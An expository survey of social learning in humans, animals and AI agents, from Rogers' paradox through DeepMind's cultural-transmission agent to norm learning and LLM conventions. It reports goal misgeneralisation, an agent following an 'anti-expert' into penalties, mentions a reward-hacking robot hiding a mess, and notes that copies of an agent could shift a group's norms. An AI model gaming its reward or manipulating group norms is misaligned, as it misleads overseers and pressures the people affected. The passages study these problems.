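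Part of the reason is that people who try to teach don't always do it the way the model predicts. The teaching model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the ordinary model did. In simulations with that mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the robot that assumed teaching would still have been the more accurate of the two, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways too. In a small example from Ho's first experiment, people who were showing took a more zigzag path for one of the three goals than people who were just playing, although the model predicted no difference for that goal.

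A more accurate model of the person doesn't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan gave the robot a model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour and predicted people's movements much better, but the robot's guesses about the rewards did not improve. To infer a goal, the robot needs to know how behaviour differs between goals. A model can get better at predicting habits that people have whatever their goal, such as keeping to the edge of the grid, without becoming more useful for telling the goals apart.

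With the mushrooms, by contrast, the learner that estimated what the speaker had in mind did better than those that assumed it. The results may differ because a command is easy to tell from a description, whereas someone who takes a detour across safe tiles may or may not be teaching. Adults who teach infants avoid this problem by making eye contact and changing their voice before they begin. A person teaching a robot could do something similar, or tell it that the lesson has started.

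## Learning when to copy and whom to trust

A learner can recognize that a lesson has begun without knowing whether the teacher is right. Copying saves the learner the effort of finding things out, but the learner also copies the other person's mistakes, including habits that no longer work. Biologists and anthropologists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly with models of populations in which some individuals copy and others learn for themselves.

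### Why copying everyone cannot pay

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population without making it better off. *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning* (McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo, 2012) gives formulas for such models, which can be used to work through a small example.

Suppose farmers live in many valleys, and a different crop grows well in each. A farmer with the right crop raises two children, and a farmer with any other crop raises one. Farmers can always find the right crop by experimenting, but the effort reduces the number of children they raise by a quarter, to 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 on average. They can also copy a random adult, which takes no effort. If a share *q* of the adults grow the right crop, a copier raises 1 + *q* children on average.

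The value of *q* depends on how many farmers experiment. In each generation, a fifth of the adults in a valley have moved there from elsewhere and still grow the wrong crop. The other 80% either experimented or copied someone from the generation before. If a share *p* experiments, *q* settles where *q* = 0.8 × (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

| Farmers who experiment | Adults with the right crop | Children per copier | Children per experimenter |
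|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 67% | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 29% | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | – |

The first copiers do very well because almost everyone around them has experimented. They have more children, who also copy, and their share grows until only a quarter of the farmers experiment. Both kinds of farmer then raise 1.5 children, as many as everyone raised before anybody copied. Researchers call this Rogers' paradox, although *When does selection favor learning from the old* (Deffner and McElreath, 2022) points out that the result is surprising but not contradictory. Deffner and McElreath found that it also holds when the right behaviour changes over time and the population includes people of different ages.

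*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) applies the model to people who can learn from an AI system instead of from each other. The system holds the population's average knowledge from the previous time step, so its advice reflects only what people had already learned by then.

The farmers in the example never check whether the crop they copied grows. In 2007 Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed critical social learning, in which an individual copies first and learns alone only if the result is poor. If checking takes no time or effort and every farmer does this, every farmer ends up with the right crop. Newcomers still make up a fifth of the adults, so 80% of copiers succeed at once and raise two children, while the rest have to experiment and raise 1.5. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.9, up from 1.5. But the improvement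 depends on farmers noticing a failed harvest and changing what they do.

### Rules for choosing when and whom to copy

Social learning strategies are rules about when to copy and whom. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* counts at least 26 that researchers have described. Some concern when to copy, such as when one is uncertain or when learning alone would be difficult or risky. Rachel Day and colleagues gave captive monkeys puzzle boxes of varying difficulty, each with two ways to open it, and found evidence that the monkeys copied each other's method only on the difficult boxes.

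Other strategies concern whom to copy. McElreath and colleagues compare two of these mathematically. A learner who copies the majority of three people gets the right behaviour with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, where *q* is the share of people who already have it. If 80% of people have it, this raises the learner's chance to 90%, but if only 30% do, it lowers the chance to 22%. Copying the majority therefore helps preserve good behaviour that is already common, but makes it harder for new discoveries to spread.

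Copying successful people can spread a discovery. If a fraction *q* of people have the right behaviour, a learner who compares two people and copies the one who seems more successful acquires it with probability *q* + *q*(1 − *q*)(1 − 2*x*), where *x* is the chance of misjudging which is doing better. With *x* = 10%, the learner's chance rises from 30% to 47%, or from 80% to 93%. At *x* = 50%, the learner does no better than by copying someone at random. The strategy therefore requires success to be visible and to result from the behaviour being copied.

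Age can also help a learner decide whom to copy. In Deffner and McElreath's model, older people are better to copy when the environment is stable and the right behaviour is hard to learn but important for survival, since people who got it wrong are less likely to have grown old. When the environment changes quickly, their knowledge is more likely to be out of date. In the simulations, a preference for copying older people evolved only when copying was prone to error.

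### The social learning strategies tournament

Analysing strategies mathematically works only for simple ones. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, compared a much wider range by holding a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000. Entrants wrote strategies for agents in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours, each worth a different number of points. The values changed from time to time. In each round, an agent chose one of three moves:

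- **Innovate:** learn a random new behaviour and exactly what it is worth.
- **Observe:** see what another agent is doing and roughly what it earns, with occasional errors.
- **Exploit:** perform a known behaviour and collect the points.

Agents died at random. The agents with the highest average earnings were the most likely to reproduce, and their offspring usually inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population towards the end of a simulation.

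The organisers received 104 entries, and the ten that did best in one-to-one contests went on to a final. The winner, a strategy called discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would win. When the organisers changed discountmachine to learn only by innovating, it came last in the final.

Observing took as much time as innovating, and in the first stage agents learned nothing new from 53% of observations. Observing was still worthwhile because agents usually perform the best behaviour they know. Most behaviours in the tournament were worth little and a few were worth a lot. If the average is 10 points, an innovator can expect 10 from a new behaviour. An agent that knows two behaviours and picks the better one gets 15 on average, and one that knows five gets about 23. A copier benefits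 from this selection without knowing the alternatives. In simulations that removed the selection, copying did poorly.

The winner also took account of how old its information was. Suppose an agent saw a behaviour earn *w* points *i* rounds ago, the average behaviour is worth *m*, and each value changes with probability *p* per round. Its estimate of what the behaviour is worth now is

*w*(1 − *p*)^*i* + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*)

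If *w* = 30, *m* = 10 and *p* = 0.1, the estimate drops from 30 to about 22 after five rounds. Successful strategies also concentrated their learning just after earnings fell, when something in the world had probably changed.

Rogers' result still applied in one respect, because strategies that did well in the tournament tended to earn less when they had a population to themselves. Pure copiers depended on others to discover new behaviours, or on copying errors that happened to introduce them. Without such errors, a population of only copiers couldn't keep its earnings up. By contrast, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* found that among people who could build on each other's contest entries, the best performers mixed copying with innovation, and those who always did one or the other did relatively badly.

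The tournament is more informative about when to copy than about whom to trust. Its agents couldn't recognise each other, so they couldn't favour a reliable demonstrator. They also had little reason to guard against bad ones, because every agent they observed was trying to earn points in the same world by the same rules.

### An agent that learned to learn from an expert

Entrants in the tournament wrote the copying rules themselves. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind instead wanted an agent to develop the ability to copy through reinforcement learning. They had already described most of the work in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022).

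The agent moves around a simulated landscape containing coloured spheres. It earns a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses a point for each one it enters out of order. The first sphere always counts as right. The computer picks a new order for every episode and doesn't reveal it. Of the (*n* − 1)! ways to go round all *n* spheres, only the hidden order and its reverse earn points, so an agent that picks a way round at random is right with probability 2/(*n* − 1)!, which is 1/12 for five spheres.

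The agent can often watch an expert bot that knows the order of the spheres. It is rewarded only for entering the right spheres, not for following the bot. The engineers freeze the network after training, so the agent has to hold anything it learns about a new order in its memory during the episode. In behavioural cloning, by contrast, the robot does its copying during training and then repeats what it has learned.

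The recipe has five ingredients:

- **Memory:** the network carries information forward from one moment to the next.
- **An expert:** the bot demonstrates a correct order.
- **Expert dropout:** the bot vanishes and reappears at random during an episode, so the agent earns more if it remembers the route.
- **An attention loss:** during training, the network also has to predict where the other player is relative to itself. This makes it keep track of the bot.
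- **Adaptive difficulty:** the computer makes the landscapes larger, bumpier and more cluttered as the agent gets better at learning from the bot, and easier again if it starts to fail.

To test whether all of these were necessary, the team removed them in turn and trained each version ten times from different starting points.

| Left out | What happened |
|---|---|
| The expert | The agent learned to avoid the spheres altogether |
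| Memory | The agent scored nothing |
| Attention loss | The agent treated the bot as background and scored nothing |
| Expert dropout | The agent followed the bot but couldn't carry on without it |
| Adaptive difficulty | In complex landscapes, the agent scored much lower and learned less from the bot |

The version without dropout closely resembles earlier work by Kamal Ndousse and colleagues (2021), who invented the game on a flat grid. Their agents learned to follow experts and coped better with new environments than agents trained alone, but they didn't remember a demonstration after the expert had gone. The DeepMind team's version without dropout needed less training to score well, but failed as soon as the bot left. Dropout therefore enabled the agents to learn from the bot instead of only following it.

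### Four phases, and a score that can mislead

To measure how much an agent learns from the expert, the team compares its scores under three conditions: with the expert present throughout (*A*full), absent throughout (*A*solo), and present only for the first half (*A*half). If the expert itself scores *E*, the cultural transmission score is

CT = ½ × (*A*full − *A*solo)/*E* + ½ × (*A*half − *A*solo)/*E*

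An agent that does not use the expert scores about 0. One that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing scores about 0.75, and one that follows perfectly and remembers everything scores about 1.

In a small, flat world with four spheres and fixed difficulty, the agent went through four phases. At first it wandered around without scoring much. It then learned to follow the bot, and the CT score rose to 0.75. In the third phase, it began to remember the route when the bot vanished, and the score approached 1. Finally, it learned to find the order by itself, by trying spheres and noting which ones earned points. The CT score fell back towards 0, but the agent's earnings kept rising and eventually exceeded the bot's, because the bot always went to the centre of each sphere and the agent had discovered that touching the edge was enough.

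Agents trained without an expert never learned to experiment in this way, so copying was a step towards independent learning. By following the bot, the agent apparently learned that certain sequences of spheres earn points, which it was very unlikely to discover by chance.

Agents that learn differently can have the same CT score. Suppose the expert scores 20. One agent scores 20 with the expert present throughout, 0 alone and 10 with the expert present for half of the time, so its CT score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. Another agent scores 16, 0 and 14 in the same conditions, which also gives ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.75. The first agent follows the expert perfectly but forgets the route as soon as the expert leaves. The second follows less well, but it earns about 8 points in the first half and 6 after the expert has left, so it has remembered most of what it learned. A score near 0 is also ambiguous,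 because the agent may have learned nothing or may no longer need help.

The 2022 paper acknowledges that the score does not clearly separate following the expert from remembering what it did, so the team tested memory directly. The expert left for good after the first tenth of a long episode, and the agent kept scoring well for several times as long as the demonstration had lasted. The agent also learned from recordings of a human player, though all of them came from one team member.

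In another test, the agent could go round the spheres in either direction for the same points. Over 1,000 trials, every complete round it made went in the direction the bot had shown. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees, which had seen a door either lifted or slid open, were less consistent. The agent may have remembered the order of the colours or just a path through the landscape, and the result doesn't show which. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres as the bot leaves, to see whether the agent looks for the next colour or heads for the old location.

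### Is imitation itself learned?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children learn to imitate through general learning processes and contact with other people, much as they learn to read, rather than being born with a special mechanism for it. She calls imitation a "cognitive gadget". Bhoopchand and colleagues present their agent as an example of such a gadget, because nobody programmed it to copy or rewarded it for doing so.

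The experiment shows that ordinary reward can produce copying in a suitable environment, but it is much weaker evidence about children. The attention loss trained the agent to track other players before doing so had brought any reward, and the engineers kept adjusting the difficulty so that copying remained useful. Heyes could reply that infants have similar advantages. They are drawn to faces and moving bodies from very early on, and adults constantly simplify tasks for them. Her theory allows for inborn biases of this kind, as long as imitation itself is learned. But someone who thinks imitation is innate could accept the DeepMind result too, since a skill that one system learns may still be inborn in another. The team says it doesn't regard its method as a direct model of human development.

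The agent also faced an easy version of the correspondence problem, because it had the same kind of body as the bot and could score well by going where the bot went. A child copying a facial expression has the harder task of matching a movement she sees to one she can only feel.

*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that one general mechanism for learning from reward can explain several strategies that researchers had treated as separate specialised rules, such as copying the majority and copying successful people. If so, people may learn whom to copy the same way they learn other things, by finding out which choices lead to reward.

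### The partner who goes the wrong way

An agent that uses its rewards to learn whom to copy should stop copying someone when doing so loses it points. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this by pairing the DeepMind agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the bot from sphere to sphere, losing points, and scored far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent's network receives its latest reward as an input, so, unlike the game players misled by a false warning in the previous section, the agent received evidence against its guide each time it followed.

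Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Unlike the faulty reward in the first section, which let a robot score well by hiding the mess, the reward here was correct. The agent earned points only for entering the right spheres, but in training the bot always led it to them, so following the bot and visiting the right spheres produced the same behaviour.

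It also differs from a simple breakdown. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which did it little harm. With the anti-expert, it still crossed rough ground and avoided obstacles skilfully, which is why the result was so bad.

The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example conversations in which a computer works out a sum such as *j* + *o* − 6 after asking the user for the two unknown values. Given 6 + 2, the model often asked, "What's 6?" Every example had included a question before the answer, and the model reproduced that pattern even when there were no unknown values.

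### What had the agent learned?

The simplest reading is that the agent had learned to follow its partner. It may instead have been trying to visit the right spheres while trusting the bot completely, but the penalties count against this. A bot that knows the order never enters a wrong sphere, so an agent that treated penalties as evidence would have needed only one or two to learn that this bot didn't know the order.

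An example in the 2022 paper separates the two readings more clearly. The bot visited the spheres in the correct order for 900 steps, then switched to a wrong order. By then the agent had seen the same demonstration that normally enabled it to continue alone, so if it had been aiming for the right spheres, it could have ignored the bot and kept going. Instead it followed the bot to the wrong ones.

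The agent's behaviour fits a two-part rule: go where the bot goes if it is visible, and otherwise repeat what it did. "Follow your partner" alone doesn't explain why, when a bot showed a wrong route and then vanished, the agent went on repeating that route. Penalties play no part in the two-part rule, which earned nearly all the available points in training. Penalties may even have made the agent more likely to copy a wrong route. In training, it lost points only when it strayed from the bot's route, so it may have learned to respond to a penalty by following more closely, though nobody has tested this explanation.

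Whether such a rule counts as a goal depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour looks like competent pursuit of some outcome, without assuming that the network represents a goal internally. By the test from the first section, following the bot counts to some extent, because the agent kept doing it across new landscapes and around new obstacles.

Their definition also requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, and this second condition is harder to satisfy. An agent paired with an anti-expert from the start would have to find the right order by trial and error, and this agent couldn't solve the task when it was alone from the start. The agent that had learned to experiment was trained in the simple world with fixed difficulty. Adaptive difficulty kept making the task harder before the agent could learn to experiment,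 so the training that produced the best copier also kept it dependent on the expert. Even so, the agent could have done better by avoiding the spheres. The bot that changes its route halfway is a clearer case of goal misgeneralisation, because by then the agent should have had everything it needed to score well.

### Training with unreliable experts

The agent had never met a bad expert in training, so it had no reason to learn to recognise one. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training it with varied experts, including clumsy ones and ones with other goals. The agent might then learn its own social learning strategy, copying some partners and exploring alone when it met others.

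Clumsy partners alone would probably not teach the agent distrust. The agent already coped with a bot whose movements were partly random, and could find and remember the right route until the noise exceeded 30%. To learn distrust, it would need partners that are reliably wrong, because a clumsy expert still heads for the right spheres and is worth following.

It would also need enough bad partners. Suppose an episode allows 20 visits to spheres. Following a good partner earns 20 points, while following a bad one earns 1 for the first sphere and loses 19 after that, for a total of −18. An agent that stopped following after its first penalty would finish on 0. If one partner in 100 is bad, stopping early gains an average of only 0.18 points per episode, and training may hardly favour it. If one in four is bad, it gains 4.5 points. But with too many bad partners, the agent may never learn to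 copy at all, because following would no longer earn the points that first teach it to copy. Introducing bad partners only after the agent has learned to follow might avoid this.

In a simpler case, the platform game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level learned to run to the end even when the coin was somewhere else. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented this, but they didn't try it on the agent that followed the anti-expert.

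The designers also have to anticipate what kind of variety the agent will need in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurants for Alice's meetings with friends and keeps doing so during a pandemic, when she would rather make a video call. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data. Most of the paper's examples, though not the DeepMind agent, were deliberately built to go wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is.

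Another option is to train several networks that all do well in training and have the system ask a person when they disagree. If training produced both a network that follows its partner and one that seeks the right spheres, both might follow the anti-expert at first, since the order is hidden, but they would disagree after the first penalty. But if the system acts only when all the networks agree, it may ask too often to be useful.

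Even an agent that has learned to drop bad partners might rely on penalties arriving immediately, as they do in the game. Outside the game, penalties may be delayed. For example, if a robot copies a careless cook and puts the milk back in the wrong cupboard, nothing will seem wrong until the next morning.

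## Norms: learning what a group expects

A cupboard is the wrong place for the milk only because the family expects to find it in a different one. To learn this, a robot must find out what the people in the house expect of each other. The first section defined norms in terms of such expectations. *The Grammar of Society* (2006), by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, gives a more exact definition, which helps separate norms from other regular behaviour that looks the same to an observer.

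### When a rule is a norm

On Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough of the members meet two conditions:

1. They know the rule and the kind of situation it applies to.
2. They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough other people follow it and that enough other people expect them to follow it too.

Some people comply with a norm simply because they find other people's expectations reasonable, while others comply only if they think someone might punish or reward them. A norm can therefore exist without punishment, although many definitions give punishment a larger role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, for example, describes norms as rules that social sanctions and pressure typically keep in place.

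A norm can exist while nobody follows it, because the second condition only describes what people would do if they had the right beliefs. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, who were starving hunter-gatherers, repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help. They rarely had to return a favour, but they had a reason to hide the work only if they had a norm of returning favours.

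The definition also requires that people's interests partly conflict. Suppose two people are waiting for a bus. If both queue, each gets 3 points. If one pushes in front of the other, the pusher gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both push, each gets 1. Someone who cares only about these points does better by pushing, whatever the other person does.

Now suppose someone who pushes in front of a person who is queueing loses 2 points to guilt or angry looks. If *p* is the chance that the other person queues, queueing is worth 3*p* on average and pushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Queueing is better if *p* exceeds ½, so people queue as long as they expect most others to. This is roughly what Bicchieri means when she writes that a norm transforms a conflict into a problem of coordination. It also fits a common result in experiments, where players cooperate at first and largely stop once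 a few have cheated.

Driving on the right is different, because nobody gains by driving on the left while everyone else keeps right. A driver only has to know what the others do. Bicchieri calls a rule of this kind a convention. To tell the cases apart, we can ask what a person would do if the people around her changed:

| What she does now | If others stopped doing it | If others still did it but didn't expect it of her |
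|---|---|---|
| Brushes her teeth (habit) | Carries on | Carries on |
| Avoids liver because she hates the taste (preference) | Carries on | Carries on |
| Doesn't hurt people for no reason (moral belief) | Carries on | Carries on |
| Drives on the right (convention) | Changes sides | Carries on |
| Queues (social norm) | Pushes in | May push in |
| Avoids a harmless food that her group forbids (social norm) | May eat it | May eat it |

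People apply their moral beliefs to everyone, unlike their habits and preferences. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), Bicchieri points out that people accept "nobody else pays" as a reason for not paying dues, but don't accept "the other soldiers did it" as a reason for killing prisoners.

Real cases are often mixed. A driver on the wrong side of the road endangers other people, who blame him, so a convention about driving can turn into a social norm. People may also follow a food taboo for different reasons. One person finds the food disgusting, another believes that God forbids it, and a third would happily eat it if the neighbours didn't mind. The taboo is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense only if enough people are like the third.

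A newcomer can't see any of this, only that none of the three people eats the food. This makes prohibitions hard to learn. A record of behaviour isn't enough, just as it wasn't for the agents that learned altruism from two cultural groups.

### Children who correct a puppet

Objections give a newcomer better evidence, and young children object readily. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught new games to 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. In one, called "daxing", an adult pushed a block across a board with a bat until it fell into a gutter. She also tilted the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a puppet called Max said he would dax and tilted the board. In the comparison tasks, the adult presented both actions as equally good without naming a game, and Max said only that he would show the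 child something.

When tilting was a mistake, the three-year-olds told Max much more often that this was not how it was done. The two-year-olds rarely said this, but they also objected more to mistakes if we count plain orders such as "Take the stick!" as objections.

Another experiment tested whether three-year-olds understand that a game's rules apply only within the game. After 24 children learned a game with building blocks, Max said either that he would join the game or that he would rather build something. In both cases he then ignored the rules and built something. The children protested more when he had said he would play. They seem to have understood that the rules applied only to people playing the game.

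The children had more than a silent demonstration to learn from, though, because the adult had named the game and either pointed out the mistake or explained the rules. They may also have objected because Max said he would do one thing and then did another. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) discusses what such protests in general can and can't show about an understanding of norms. Children who had hesitated to correct Max's practical mistakes in a warm-up also protested less during the games, so some who stayed silent may have noticed the breach but been too shy to speak.

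Adults, too, tend to mistake advice for rules. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants passed on what they had learned to others, who then taught the next generation. The first generation learned only that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was unwise, not whether it was allowed. By the fourth generation, people concluded that the action was forbidden and that anyone who did it would be punished. Teachers had increasingly left out the facts and just said things like "Don't eat the purple berries!", which learners took as a sign that the action was prohibited. Later learners would need the missing reason to tell whether the rule still served a purpose.

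### Why a pointless taboo can help

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) reports an experiment in which agents learned by reinforcement learning to forage in a simulated world where one kind of berry was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so it was hard for an agent to connect the harm with the berry.

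The researchers compared three versions of this world. The first had no taboo. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and other agents punished it. Agents learned to avoid the poison better in this version because the punishment came sooner than the harm. The third version added a taboo on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" deprived the agents of good food and exposed them to more punishment, yet the group as a whole earned more.

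According to the researchers, the extra rule helps agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general. More rules give agents more practice at recognising breaches and responding to them, so they reliably enforce and obey the useful taboo sooner. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports the benefit in the middle stages of learning. That makes sense if the agents eventually get enough practice from the useful rule alone.

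This may help explain why human societies have so many rules about food, clothing and gestures that serve no obvious purpose. It doesn't show that any particular human taboo arose this way. The researchers also decided in advance which berries were taboo, so the agents adapted to the rules but didn't create them.

### Learning a norm from public punishment

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the rules emerge from the agents' own behaviour. An agent can "zap" any other agent within range. A zap freezes its target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards costs the target 10 points. Every agent receives a record of all zaps, and of all occasions when an agent could have zapped another and didn't. Each agent then learns in two ways:

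- A classifier, which is a neural network that sorts cases into categories, looks at the scene just before each occasion and learns to predict whether a zap followed. It thus estimates what the group disapproves of.
- Reinforcement learning trains the agent's behaviour. Besides its ordinary points, the agent earns a bonus for zapping someone when the classifier predicts disapproval and pays a penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping someone when it doesn't.

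The bonus rewards agents for punishing as the group does, and the zaps give them a reason to comply. The designers built in the motive to punish as others do, but people seem to learn at least some of it socially. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies.

In one of the two test games, 16 agents can plant and eat red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double points for red berries, and the other half get double for green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent benefits from leaving it to others. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, which makes it easy to spot agents that eat without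 planting. In the other game, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up before apples will grow.

The researchers compared these groups with groups of otherwise similar agents that had no bonus for punishing with the group. Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game, agents with the bonus coordinated better and earned more, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. The total number of zaps was about the same in the berry game and higher in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped and why.

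The agents amplified whatever pattern of punishment appeared early on. If some agents happened to plant blue berries at first and punish others who didn't, the whole group could settle on blue, even though no agent preferred it.

Another difficulty was that if the classifier kept learning throughout, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell back, so the researchers stopped its training after 50 million steps. They suspect that once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no more examples of it and loses its ability to predict the group's disapproval, so the behaviour can return. An agent that learned only from the zaps it witnessed still did better than the comparison agents, but not as well as one with the full public record.

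Agents also zap each other to reach a berry first, and the classifier can't distinguish these zaps from disapproval. A car horn is similarly ambiguous, since it may express disapproval or warn of danger. People can usually tell which from the circumstances, but the classifier gets only a single image, which provides little context.

### Inferring rules without punishment

An agent can also learn a rule by noticing that other agents pass up something they would normally want. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built a learner that assumes everyone follows the same rules while otherwise pursuing their own interests. For each possible rule, it updates its belief by

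P(rule | actions) ∝ P(actions | rule) × P(rule)

The learner calculates P(actions | rule) by using the noisy-choice model from inverse reinforcement learning to predict what an agent that obeyed the rule would do.

Suppose a learner gives a 5% probability to a rule against taking apples from someone else's land. It then sees an agent walk past an apple on a neighbour's land. An agent would do this 95% of the time if the rule existed and 20% of the time if it didn't, so the odds of the rule rise by a factor of 95/20 = 4.75. The probability is 20% after one such observation, 54% after two and 96% after four. If the learner then sees someone take an apple, which happens 5% of the time with the rule and 80% without it, the probability falls to 63%.

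The learner joined three experienced agents in a world with apple trees, a river that needed cleaning, and marked territories. The experienced agents followed five rules out of 68 that the learner considered possible. The learner picked up most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier agents that learned norms by trial and error needed millions. When the experienced agents followed the rules, the group collected more apples and few fields dried out. Without the rules, the fields dried out rapidly.

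But the learner did badly on a rule that farmers must pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often failed. The learner ended up only 40% confident in the rule on average, because it often concluded that a duty didn't exist when it was just hard to fulfil.

The learner also accepted too many rules. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. Some of the extras overlapped with real rules. Others prohibited things that had never had a chance to happen. For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because it never saw anyone do so, but the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. A newcomer has the same difficulty with food taboos. More observation of the same kind made the problem worse. The share of accepted rules that were real fell from 47% a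 quarter of the way through to 32% at the end.

The researchers then gave the agents limited lifespans and replaced each agent that died with a newcomer. A rule against taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn it from everyone. But duties tied to a role faded even when agents lived for 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. That cleaner was also unsure of the rules and sometimes gave up halfway through a job.

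Three agents that started without any rules still came to agree on some, many of them pointless. Each agent tried out possible rules, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that the rules existed. No punishment was necessary because the designers had given the agents a preference for complying with any rule they believed existed. This built-in preference is an advantage of working with machines, but it also allows a mistaken inference about the group to become a real norm.

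### How language models settle on a convention

Language models can reach agreement without any such design. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked one of ten letters each. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had access to only its last five interactions and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

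The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024. With three of them, a single letter became dominant by about round 15. The oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter. These are conventions by Bicchieri's definition, since an agent gains nothing by using a different letter from the rest.

Some letters became the norm more often than others, even when single agents had no clear preference. With only Q and M to choose from, a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction, the figure was 56.3%. The bias appeared in how agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences such as this grew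 as the agents interacted, and M usually became the norm. Testing agents individually, before they had any memories, would have missed the bias.

Next, the researchers let a group settle on one letter and added committed agents, which always used the other. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% has been enough to overturn a convention. With language models, the necessary share ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

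It is hard to know how far this extends to conventions that matter, such as those about greetings, money or gender, because nobody cares which letter wins and models have already learned a great deal about these other subjects from their training text. The differences between models are also a reason to be cautious about using them as stand-ins for people, and *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* argues that biases in language models may distort simulated debates. Researchers have begun to study groups that include people as well, as in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026).

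### Should an agent aim to fit in?

Some researchers think that fitting in with a group is a good target for an agent, although learning what the group does and punishes doesn't show the agent whether the group is right. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, starts from the observation that people act differently with friends, with family and at work. Appropriate behaviour for an AI system likewise depends on its role, so a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service agent. People will judge the system by these standards anyway, so its designers have a reason to understand them.

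Designers who aim for appropriateness also don't have to settle disagreements about religion or politics first, because people who disagree about these can often agree on how a guest should behave. A newcomer will also find it hard to judge which rules are pointless. In Köster's experiment, an agent that learned the second berry was harmless might have concluded that the taboo served no purpose, even though the taboo helped the group avoid poison.

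Groups sometimes keep norms that harm their members or that most of them dislike. Bicchieri describes how this can happen when people hide their opinions. Suppose most women in a community dislike wearing a veil, but each believes that the others wear it out of conviction. All of them comply, and each woman's compliance reinforces the others' mistaken belief. An agent that learned from their behaviour would conclude that the community supports the rule. If it also objected to breaches, it would add to the pressure to comply. People also tend to think a practice is right simply because it is widespread, so asking them may not correct the agent's error.

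Many copies of one agent could do this on a large scale, or could change a norm that people were happy with. In Ashery's experiments, a few agents that never gave way sometimes changed what everyone else did. Whoever controls such agents may therefore gain influence over a group's norms without persuading anyone.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest a compromise based on how people seem to handle rules. An agent would follow learned rules in familiar situations, adapt them to new ones by considering their purpose, and help form new rules by agreement where that is worth the effort. The agent would need to know each rule's purpose, which people often leave out when they pass the rule on. The compromise also leaves open what the agent should do when it understands a rule's purpose and that purpose is bad, such as keeping one class of people below another.

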